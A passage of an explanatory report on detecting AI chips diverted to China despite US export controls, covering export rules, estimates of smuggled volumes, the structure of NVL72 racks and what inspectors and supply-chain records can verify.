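# Detecting diverted AI chips: how checking installed rack-scale systems differs from checking individual chips

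## What diversion means and how many chips are thought to have been diverted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training a large model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. An accelerator does thousands of them at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. The best known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Buyers usually receive the chips already installed in a server, commonly with eight GPUs, or in a rack-scale system, which is a cabinet of computing trays, switches, power and cooling that runs as one computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack-scale system with 72 GPUs.

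The United States limits who may have these chips. Diversion means moving controlled hardware to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not cover. The destination that worries American officials most is China. The hardware often leaves the United States lawfully, for example to a company in Singapore or Malaysia. A checker who wants to confirm that it stayed there may be able to enter the building only with the permission of the company under suspicion.

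### The controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants or refuses licences and inspects buyers abroad. The Justice Department prosecutes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, gives the general motive for the controls: states want a lead in the most powerful chips for the geopolitical and technological advantage it brings. The official reasons are more specific. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what a hostile government could do with models that run on large pools of these chips, including developing weapons of mass destruction, coordinating cyber-espionage and spreading disinformation. (The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" chips, after an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". They are the same chips.)

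BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does just under 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. The most capable chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and computers containing them fall under entry 4A090. An exporter needs a licence to send these chips or computers to China, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. In most such cases, BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse the licence.

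The H200 is the large exception. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that China and Macau together will receive no more than half as many units as American customers have received, and that the exports will not delay any American order. An independent US laboratory must check every shipment but may test only a sample. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred parties from logging in. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the announcement that sales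 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology (BIS, 2026).

Only about 40,000 of these chips have reached the mainland, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about another 600,000 are still in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports.

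The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Only one of two identical racks in the same Malaysian building may therefore need a licence, so an inspector has to know who owns each rack before deciding what paperwork to ask for. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

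### Smuggling, renting and breaking a licence condition

Press coverage often runs together three ways in which a Chinese company might end up using restricted chips, and they leave very different evidence.

Smuggling means physically taking hardware into China without the required licence. The first leg of the journey may look legitimate. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and neither destination required a licence at the time. Diversion is a wider term that also includes hardware reaching a forbidden user without crossing the Chinese border, such as a server that a Malaysian buyer hands to a Chinese company's local subsidiary without a licence.

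In renting, or remote access, a Chinese company pays a data centre abroad to use its chips over the internet, so the hardware does not move. On 11 November, Grunewald described this as generally legal, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Eight days later, that description was no longer reliable, because an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H200s or, at Nvidia's published speeds, a little over four GB200 NVL72 racks. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, linked sites count together towards the limit.

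The new requirement does not cover smaller rentals or the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social networks. Data centres that were already renting above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster describe BIS's assertions about whether the earlier rentals were lawful as contestable.

In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that it makes no sense to restrict the sale of a chip while leaving its computing power open to rent, and warned that limiting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to turn to American ones. BIS has now acted on foreign data centres, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

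An unlicensed rental is almost impossible to detect by counting machines. Every serial number can match and every rack can be in its proper place while a customer that BIS would have refused uses the machines remotely.

A physical count can also miss a breach of a licence condition. If a Chinese company installs licensed H200s at the address on the application and then lets a barred military institute log in, the evidence is in customer records. If the exporter ships more than the permitted half, its sales ledger will hold the evidence. BIS says it will routinely confirm exporters' certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Physical checks are best suited to catching smuggling, and most published estimates of the scale of diversion cover smuggling.

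### Estimates of scale

Because chips vary so much in performance, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest public attempt to estimate the total diverted, counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one.

In June 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI, a research institute, published figures in April 2026 that run to the end of 2025 and exclude rented computing power.

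| Figure | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public allegations, added up | almost 300,000 | none given |
| Model from diversion evidence | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Model from resale evidence | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Blend of the two models | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The top row adds up cases from indictments and investigative reporting, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the total. One, the US prosecution over servers made by Super Micro, involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves about 111,000 at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not all find in a 2025 audit. Both cases are contested. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Without Megaspeed, the total falls to roughly 170,000.

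In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a pass-through company and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI found that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty and a Taiwanese broker has pleaded guilty; neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. So the tally may well overstate what reached China in the cases it covers, but it probably understates total smuggling because it includes only what journalists and prosecutors have found and made public.

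Epoch AI's diversion model tries to correct the raw tally of allegations by discounting it for false or overstated reports, then scaling it up for undetected smuggling. The second step has the larger effect. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion has come to light, with a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the top at 60%). Dividing the raw tally by a quarter would give more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The model's median is less than half of that because the model applies the discounts first.

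The assumption that a quarter of diversion has surfaced rests mostly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI chose a higher rate than those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier shipments. That seems sensible, but it is an argument by analogy, and nobody has measured the rate for chips. If half of all diversion has surfaced instead of a quarter, the estimate of diverted chips would be half as large.

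The resale model instead estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is not illegal and dealers advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores a month later. Their reporters spoke to 36 sellers in total. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 for 2024) by the yearly volume of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds a margin for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Multiplying two such uncertain numbers produces a long upper tail, which is why this model gives higher estimates. The estimate would be too high if dealers exaggerate their sales, or if they sell to one another and the same chips count twice. It would be too low if private imports are more common than the roughly 18% that Epoch AI assumes.

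The rough agreement between the two models is some reassurance, but less than it seems, because the estimates are not independent. Five of the named cases appear in the evidence for both models. The resale model also takes its structure and several of its numbers from CNAS, as does a separate estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. This figure can't be converted into a number of diverted chips, because it combines chips that were smuggled with chips that were rented without being moved. The smuggled part could be too high or too low, because smuggling is hard to detect. The rented part could be too high if it counts whole data centres that also serve other customers, and too low if Chinese tenants rent through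 intermediaries.

The share also depends on the estimate of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rentals, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be a little under a quarter of the 2.8 million, though Epoch AI itself puts the share at roughly a third.

The true figure may have grown. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would exceed the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's whole tally, although some of them may be the same chips. Nanos and colleagues, at the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, give a higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the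 Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts is roughly ten to fifteen times as much.

Much of the SemiAnalysis evidence is private, but some of it is public trade data. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could have innocent explanations, since China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the customs code also covers ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues rely instead on the price of servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia, which average $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of AI servers. Juniewicz made a narrower comparison for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded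 $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap like that supports the view that smuggling runs to billions of dollars, but it can't be used to identify individual smuggled chips.

Members of Congress pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the number of diverted chips at hearings in the first week of December 2026. They did not get a figure, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). McGuire proposes that investigators go through Nvidia and all of its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

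### The two questions a verifier faces

That kind of work begins with a company's declaration that it has certain machines at a certain address. The first question is whether those machines are there. In principle, this has a definite answer because there is a list to check against. The Megaspeed dispute is largely about this question.

The second question is whether there is hardware that nobody declared, and there is no list to check for it. Chips that passed through a shell company and a chain of brokers may not appear in any owner's declaration, so even a flawless inspection of every declared site would not find them. Epoch AI's assumption that three quarters of diversion has gone undetected is, in effect, a guess at the share of diverted chips that nobody declared.

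## What an inspector can identify and count: chip, board, tray, rack and site

An inspector checking a declaration of several thousand GPUs will not see any of them by walking through the data centre. The GPUs sit under metal cooling plates on circuit boards, inside closed drawers called trays, which are mounted in racks taller than a person. Counting the racks takes minutes. Counting the trays takes longer, and counting the GPUs requires either software or a technician who can open the machines. Each count supports a different claim about what is in the building, so a declaration has to specify whether it gives the number of racks, trays or GPUs.

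### Inside a GB200 or GB300 rack

Nvidia's *Hardware* documentation for its GB200 NVL72 rack lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. A compute tray is a flat drawer with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare work for the GPUs. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so it is a separate computer. It holds two boards, each with one CPU and two GPUs, as Patel, Chu and Tseng explain in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (2024). One rack therefore contains 36 of these boards and 72 GPUs.

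The switch trays contain no GPUs. They pass data between the GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, so that all 72 can work on one problem. The links run through 5,184 copper cables at the back of the cabinet. Patel and colleagues calculate that optical links would have used nearly 20 kilowatts more per rack and cost far more. Copper can carry such fast signals only a short distance, so all 72 GPUs share a cabinet.

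Seen from the front, the rack holds ten compute trays, then nine switch trays, then eight more compute trays, according to Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to about 50 volts of direct current, and a metal bar down the back of the rack distributes it to the trays.

The whole rack uses roughly 120 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues put an ordinary server rack at up to 12 kilowatts and a rack of air-cooled H100s at about 40. Fans can't remove 120 kilowatts of heat from such a small space, so pipes carry liquid to cooling plates on the GPUs and CPUs. Lenovo lists its version of the newer GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of 155. Liquid removes about 90% of that rack's heat, and if the coolant arrives at 25°C, the rack needs 59 litres a minute. Lenovo estimates the noise behind a working rack at about 92 decibels.

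Lenovo also lists weights of 185 kg for an empty cabinet, 17 kg for a switch tray and 29 kg for a compute tray. The 18 compute trays, which hold every GPU in the system, weigh 522 kg in total.

An inspector has to know a rack's model to work out how many GPUs it holds. Nvidia designed another version of the GB200, the NVL36x2, for buildings that could not power or cool a full NVL72. It spreads 72 GPUs over two neighbouring cabinets. In July 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most GB200 buyers to choose it. An inspector who counts 100 cabinets could be looking at 7,200 GPUs if they are NVL72s, or 3,600 if they are NVL36x2s.

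### What changes with Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia offers its rack in a single size, the VR NVL72, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). That removes the ambiguity over half-filled cabinets, but for a while it was unclear what counted as a GPU. Nvidia originally called the rack the NVL144 because Huang had decided to count computing dies (pieces of silicon), and each GPU contains two. In December 2025 the company went back to counting whole GPUs. A declaration of 7,200 "GPUs" would have described 50 racks under the earlier count, rather than 100.

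The new rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as before, and 36 switch chips, twice as many as the GB200 NVL72. The compute tray has changed more. Nvidia removed its internal cables and divided it into modules that plug into one another. Huang said this cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. The GPUs still come in pairs, on two modules that each carry two GPUs and one CPU. A technician can presumably also remove a pair much faster than before, and the same design would help an inspector who wanted to look inside.

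Power consumption is a less reliable guide to the number of GPUs with this generation than it was with earlier ones. Chu and colleagues describe two standard settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU, which the owner selects in software. The 72 GPUs in one rack might therefore be limited to about 130 or 166 kilowatts, excluding the rack's other equipment.

### Eight-GPU servers and single cards

Most Blackwell GPUs go into rack-scale systems, according to Chu and colleagues, but Nvidia also sells them in eight-GPU servers and will do the same with Rubin. Nvidia lists one of these servers, the DGX B200, as 44 cm high, 90 cm deep and up to 142 kg. It has its own power supplies and fans and slides into a standard rack.

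Nine of these servers hold as many GPUs as one NVL72 and together weigh up to 1.3 tonnes. The compute trays from an NVL72 weigh less than half as much, at about 7 kg per GPU compared with 18 kg for the servers. But a server is much easier to use elsewhere, because a tray needs the 50-volt supply, coolant connections and switch trays of a compatible rack. Without those switch trays, its four GPUs lose their fast links to the other 68.

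A single card, such as the card version of the H100, is even easier to move. It plugs into a slot in an ordinary server, and one person can carry several. An Nvidia guide (2023) shows where to find the label with the card's serial number and bar code. An inspector can read the label with the machine switched off, but someone must first open the server or take the card out.

The guide also gives several ways to read a GPU's serial number electronically. One uses the operating system and Nvidia's driver. Another uses the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, but some servers do not have one, and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

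Electronic readings can also produce a wrong count. In the manual for its monitoring software, Nvidia warns that GPUs on the same board may share a board serial number. If the two GPUs on each GB200 board did so, a full rack of 72 GPUs would return only 36 different serial numbers, and an inspector might conclude that half the GPUs were missing. A registry that records only board serial numbers therefore can't always be used to count chips. Nvidia recommends using the UUID, a separate identifier for each GPU.

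### The levels compared

The table below applies to a GB200 or GB300 NVL72. "Smallest removable part" means the smallest GPU-containing part that a technician would ordinarily take out.

| Level | What identifies it | Readable while closed and switched off? | Smallest removable part | How easily it moves and works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (one GPU) | UUID and a secret key inside the chip | No | None | Tiny, but in practice it travels with its board |
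| Board (two GPUs) | Board serial number | No, the board is inside the tray | The board | Easy to carry; needs a compatible tray |
| Compute tray (four GPUs) | Maker's label; list of parts held by the management controller | In part: the front is visible, but the label may not be | A board | 29 kg; needs a compatible rack |
| Rack (72 GPUs) | Cabinet serial number | Yes | A compute tray | Needs freight handling, about 120 kW and liquid cooling |
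| Site | Address, owner and power connection | Yes | A rack | Does not move |

The board is the smallest practical unit because the CPU is soldered to it. Lenovo tells customers that replacing a CPU means replacing the whole module, which also holds the GPUs. A cooling plate covers each GPU, so opening the tray may not expose any marking on the chip.

Manufacturers differ over who may remove a tray. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* has instructions for customers to replace power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and storage drives, but none for compute trays. Lenovo sells compute trays singly in their own packaging and recommends keeping spares equal to at least 2% of the trays in use. It also recommends a mechanical lift, which lets one person do the work. HPE lists compute trays as separate items for a related Nvidia system. A boxed tray outside any rack is therefore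 ordinary in a data centre, and an empty slot may only mean that a tray is away for repair.

### What a rack proves and what a chip proves

A rack is hard to move or hide, and an inspector can watch it work. It needs a strong floor, a large power supply at one spot and a way to get rid of heat, which limits the buildings that could house it. But the building does not need its own water supply for cooling, because Supermicro sells units that transfer heat from the liquid coolant to the air in the room.

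Finding a rack in place doesn't prove that its original trays and chips are still inside. After a year of ordinary repairs, a rack that has never left the building may contain several trays that did not come with it from the factory. Lenovo ties its support to the rack's serial number, but an inspector can't tell from that number which 72 GPUs are inside. Someone who wanted to divert the GPUs could also remove them and leave the rack where it was.

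A chip can be identified much more reliably. Recent Nvidia GPUs support attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Neither a copied label nor a cheaper GPU in the same kind of tray would pass this test. But the chip is small and portable, and nobody can see it once it is installed. A genuine GPU also gives the same proof in Johor as in Shanghai, so an inspector needs other evidence of its location.

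Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The approach is promising, but picking out one GPU among thousands of the same model is harder than doing so in a small test.

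A working NVL72 can also provide evidence of location that separate chips cannot. Lenovo specifies that the NVLink connections in its version do not extend beyond the cabinet. If 72 GPUs are exchanging data at full NVLink speed, they are almost certainly in one cabinet, and an inspector who finds one has found the other 71. In an eight-GPU server, finding one GPU locates only seven others. This inference requires a trustworthy speed measurement, because a speed shown on the owner's screen is only as reliable as the owner's software.

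An inspector therefore gets the strongest evidence by standing beside a running rack while its GPUs respond to identity checks. Even then, the inspector needs some assurance that the responses come from that rack and not from another machine on the network.

An inspector can check far less on a crated rack. Lenovo ships its racks without water and under pressurised nitrogen, so a rack in a warehouse can't simply be plugged in for an inspection. If the crate is opened, the inspector can read the cabinet's serial number and count the fronts of the trays, but can't query the unpowered GPUs for their identities. Weighing the crate would help detect only large losses. Removing all 18 compute trays would reduce the weight by about half a tonne, but removing one would change the weight of a two-ton system by less than 2%.

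Remote checks have the same gap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar considers timing a chip's replies to trusted servers to bound its location, and finds that the method offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Crated racks are also the easiest to send somewhere else, so an inspector should record them separately from working racks, even where the serial numbers on both match the list.

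### Does the weight of a rack prevent smuggling?

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He gave the systems' size as a reason not to worry, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and "you're not going to be putting that in your pocket or your backpack". He added that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully.

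Smugglers have carried small electronics in luggage for decades. Nvidia's CEO was right that no one can carry an NVL72 in a backpack, but these racks can cross borders as freight. Every one in Malaysia or Singapore arrived that way and can leave the same way. They are shipped in crates, and HPE sells a ramp for unloading this type of rack. *Nvidia CEO dismisses AI chip diversion claims* (Ali, 2025) includes a reply from lawmakers in Washington that stolen cars, many of which weigh about as much as one of these racks, regularly cross borders.

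The weight argument would also apply to servers. In eight-GPU servers, 72 GPUs weigh 1.3 tonnes, which would be a considerable obstacle if two tons were a serious one, yet the Super Micro prosecution concerns servers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasts Huang's statement with that case and another over $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. She also cites a second interview, from 20 November 2025, in which Huang denied diversion. That same day, the Justice Department announced arrests over GPUs allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

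These cases are a limited rebuttal. They became public after May 2025, although Singapore was already investigating by then. They are also mostly allegations, and they involve the H100 and H200, which are not the chips in a Grace Blackwell rack. They are good evidence that heavy computing equipment can travel through ordinary freight channels, but they do not by themselves show that an NVL72 has.

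An NVL72 also doesn't have to be shipped in one piece. The compute trays account for less than a third of the complete system's two tons, and each weighs about as much as a heavy suitcase. The buyer would still need a compatible rack with switch trays, cables, power and cooling, so the trays are most useful to someone who already has such a rack or can obtain one. Rebuilding the system is a real inconvenience, but its weight does little to prevent smuggling.

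The size of a rack helps investigators because moving it takes a freight company, a customs declaration, lifting equipment, and people at the other end who know how to connect it. The companies and people involved may keep records or talk, so diverted racks probably leave much more evidence than a few cards carried in a suitcase, though possibly no one collects it. Ali reports Nvidia's position that tracing individual boards is nearly impossible once servers leave its possession. If that is true, a lack of evidence at Nvidia is not very reassuring.

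### Rack-scale systems on the Chinese market

In July 2025, two months after Huang's remarks, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China's black market. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight* highlights sellers' claims to have GB200 systems but notes that the *Financial Times* had not verified those systems. A seller can advertise such a system without having one, so an advertisement shows only that the seller expects to find a buyer.

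The sales figures in the same report were for smaller systems. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* describes a company in Anhui that offered "ready-built racks" for $489,000 and sold nearly $400 million worth. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that a rack at that price contained eight B200 GPUs, a ninth of the number in an NVL72. If the figures are correct, they are substantial evidence of trade in eight-GPU systems, but not in two-ton systems like the NVL72. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that building data centres out of smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it provides service and support only for authorised products.

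Eight-GPU machines were still being sold in 2026. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which relays another *Financial Times* report, puts the price of a DGX B300 at nearly three times the roughly $400,000 it costs in the United States. A buyer willing to pay that much can presumably also afford to ship a heavier system.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported another case. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The B300 is sold both in eight-GPU servers and in GB300 racks, so the chip's name doesn't show which kind of machine was there. The most direct evidence came a month later, when Bloomberg reported a GB300 rack at a data centre in Shanghai, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. If that report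 is right, at least one rack-scale system reached China despite its weight.

The public evidence of diversion is much better for eight-GPU servers than for complete racks. That may be because racks are harder to divert, because they are newer, or because one rack sale leaves fewer advertisements than nine server sales.

### A facility with 100 racks

If a company declares 100 GB200 NVL72 racks at one site, the site should contain 1,800 compute trays, 3,600 boards and 7,200 GPUs. The racks should use about 12 megawatts when busy.

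The company may well have more GPUs than that. If it follows Lenovo's advice on spares, it will have another 36 compute trays boxed in a storeroom, containing 144 GPUs, or two racks' worth. These are the most portable GPUs in the building, and an inspector who counted only racks would miss them and wouldn't notice if someone removed them. The declaration has to list spare trays separately. Otherwise an honest company will seem to have too many GPUs, and almost any discrepancy could be explained away as spares by a dishonest one.

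Suppose someone has removed 720 GPUs, a tenth of the installed total, either as complete racks, as trays or as boards. The table shows the result of each count, assuming that the inspector counts trays from the outside and every remaining GPU is switched on.

| What left the site | Racks counted | Compute trays counted | GPUs that prove their identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 complete racks | 90 | 1,620 | 6,480 |
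| 180 compute trays from across the site | 100 | 1,620 | 6,480 |
| 360 boards, with the trays left behind | 100 | 1,800 | 6,480 |

A rack count catches only the removal of whole racks. If trays or boards were taken instead, the inspector would still find all 100 racks. Counting trays is a large improvement for little extra work, because the inspector can tell a compute tray from a blank panel by the ports and drives on its front. A tray count would miss boards removed from inside the trays, but that seems the least likely of the three kinds of diversion, since someone would have to dismantle at least 180 trays and then find compatible trays for the boards.

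Neither count can reveal a substitution if the replacement rack looks the same from the front. GB200 and GB300 racks both have 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in the same arrangement, but a GB300 can do some low-precision calculations about 50% faster, according to Chu and colleagues. An inspector who counted trays could accept the older GB200 in place of a GB300. Checking the chips' identities would reveal the substitution if the registry records which chips the company bought.

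The identity check can miss problems that a person walking through the building would notice, even though it looks like the best of the three in the table. If the 720 missing GPUs are running somewhere else and are still connected to the company's network, all 7,200 might respond. A rack count would reveal the loss if ten cabinets had gone. An inspector counting cabinets would also see an undeclared 101st rack, which could be running in the same room without affecting the identity check because that check covers only the GPUs on its list.

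The check can also raise false alarms. One failed tray stops four GPUs from responding, and a rack that is off for maintenance stops 72. The boxed spares don't respond either. If only 6,480 GPUs respond, the inspector has a list of 720 to look for, but this doesn't prove that anyone diverted them. Somebody then has to go to the slots where those GPUs should be and find out whether the trays are broken, switched off or absent.

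The electricity meter offers a rough check on the count. Ten missing racks would reduce the expected load by about 1.2 megawatts, which should be noticeable if the company runs the remaining racks at full power during a test. In normal operation, the load varies with the work the GPUs are doing, so a dip of that size could have an innocent cause. The meter can't detect small losses. Patel and colleagues estimate the maximum power of a compute tray at 6.3 kilowatts, so one missing tray would change the total by about 0.05%.

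## The supply chain: what records should show, and what complexity does and does not protect against

To tell whether a tray is missing, inspectors need a list of the trays that should be there. Nobody keeps such a list for all exported AI hardware, so inspectors have to assemble it from the records of several companies and at least one government, each of which saw only part of the hardware's journey.

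### From Nvidia to the data centre

A cloud firm can buy Nvidia hardware from Nvidia, from a company that builds the chips into servers and racks, or from a reseller. Avellar lists Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE among the builders. Resellers usually buy from distributors, which are wholesalers that rarely deal with the final customer. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many small resellers around the world.

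The table follows a rack along the longest of these routes, assuming it leaves from the United States. An end-use statement is a buyer's signed account of who will use the hardware and for what. An export filing is an electronic notice that the exporter or the company arranging the transport sends to the US government before the goods leave. A bill of lading, or an air waybill for air freight, describes the cargo and the parties to the shipment.

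| Step | Documents | Who normally sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a builder | Purchase order, invoice | Nvidia and the builder |
| The builder assembles the rack | Build record linking chips, trays and cabinet | The builder |
| The builder sells to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to a cloud firm | Purchase order and invoice for each sale, sometimes an end-use statement | The two parties to each sale |
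| The exporter obtains permission | Licence application and licence, if the rules require one | The exporter and BIS |
| The rack leaves the United States | Export filing | The exporter, BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
| A carrier transports it | Bill of lading or air waybill, tracking data | The shipper, carrier, recipient and customs officials |
| The rack arrives | Receiving log, then the site's inventory | The warehouse or data-centre operator |

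If a rack is sold three times, the first and last invoices may not share a company name. The builder may never learn which cloud firm ends up with the rack, and that firm may have no dealings with Nvidia until something in the rack breaks.

Outsiders can see a little of this. US export filings are not public, but trade-data companies sell some shipping records, with coverage that varies by country. Reuters used records from one of these companies, ImportGenius, to find that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

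Some racks have no US export filing. If Gigabyte builds a rack in Taiwan and ships it straight to Malaysia, the rack never passes through an American port, and the nearest equivalent to a US filing is a Taiwanese customs declaration. US export law still applies to the chips, but BIS has to ask Gigabyte or the Taiwanese government for the paperwork.

### Building the list

Avellar describes a two-stage document check. A reviewer first checks that the licence, export filing, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The reviewer then compares those papers with the tracking data, bill of lading and receiving log to establish whether the same goods travelled and arrived. The reviewer could be BIS, the exporter's own staff or an outside auditor, and would follow a random sample of chips because tracing every one would take too long.

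For an inspection, the list also needs serial numbers. BIS's licence and export records give quantities and end users, so an inspector could learn from them to expect 7,200 GPUs but couldn't identify any of them. Nvidia should know which GPUs it made, and the builder should know which cabinet each one went into. Without the builder's record, an inspector could confirm that a cabinet is the right one and that the GPUs inside are genuine, but not that those GPUs left the factory in that cabinet.

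An even larger difficulty is that licences and export filings record shipments, so, as Avellar points out, they show the total a company has received over time, not what it has now.

Suppose export filings show that 110 racks were shipped over two years to the company that declares 100. It returned three faulty racks to the builder, sold five to another cloud firm and has two in a freight warehouse. The expected number on the floor is therefore 110 − 3 − 5 − 2 = 100, which matches the declaration. But an inspector with only the export filings would conclude that ten racks, or 720 GPUs, had disappeared.

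A company that had diverted ten racks could give the same explanation, so each subtraction needs a supporting record that the company did not write. The builder should have logged the three returns. The warehouse should have the two stored racks on its stock list, and the inspector can go there to see them. The five resold racks should be in the other cloud firm's receiving log. They also have to go onto that firm's list, or nobody will count them even though they still work.

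US record-keeping rules do not generally require owners to keep the inventory logs that would make this easy. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres that BIS approves in advance. They must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar suggests that BIS could extend the requirement to others. Doing so would probably help inspectors more than any other change to record-keeping, because they would start with a dated statement of current stock and could hold the owner accountable for it.

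The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 will also improve the records for new shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries it covers. It does much less for the records of hardware already there. Much of that hardware arrived when no licence was needed, so BIS received no licence application identifying who would use it.

Avellar rates documentary checks low for effectiveness and on-site inspections high. Documents can be false, and a buyer can hide behind companies whose ownership is hard to trace, so the checks would mainly catch people of low or moderate sophistication. Avellar would limit them to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because following every resale is not feasible. That is a sensible use of auditors' time, but it would leave nobody checking the resale network, where an intermediary can divert a legitimate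 shipment.

The paper also proposes an online platform on which language models would do much of the reading. This would save labour, but getting access to the records is the harder problem. An American auditor can't examine the invoices of a reseller in Kuala Lumpur unless the reseller agrees or a government compels it to.

### Who is responsible after a resale

Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a distributor or reseller does with their products only if they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. In export law, knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and investigators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

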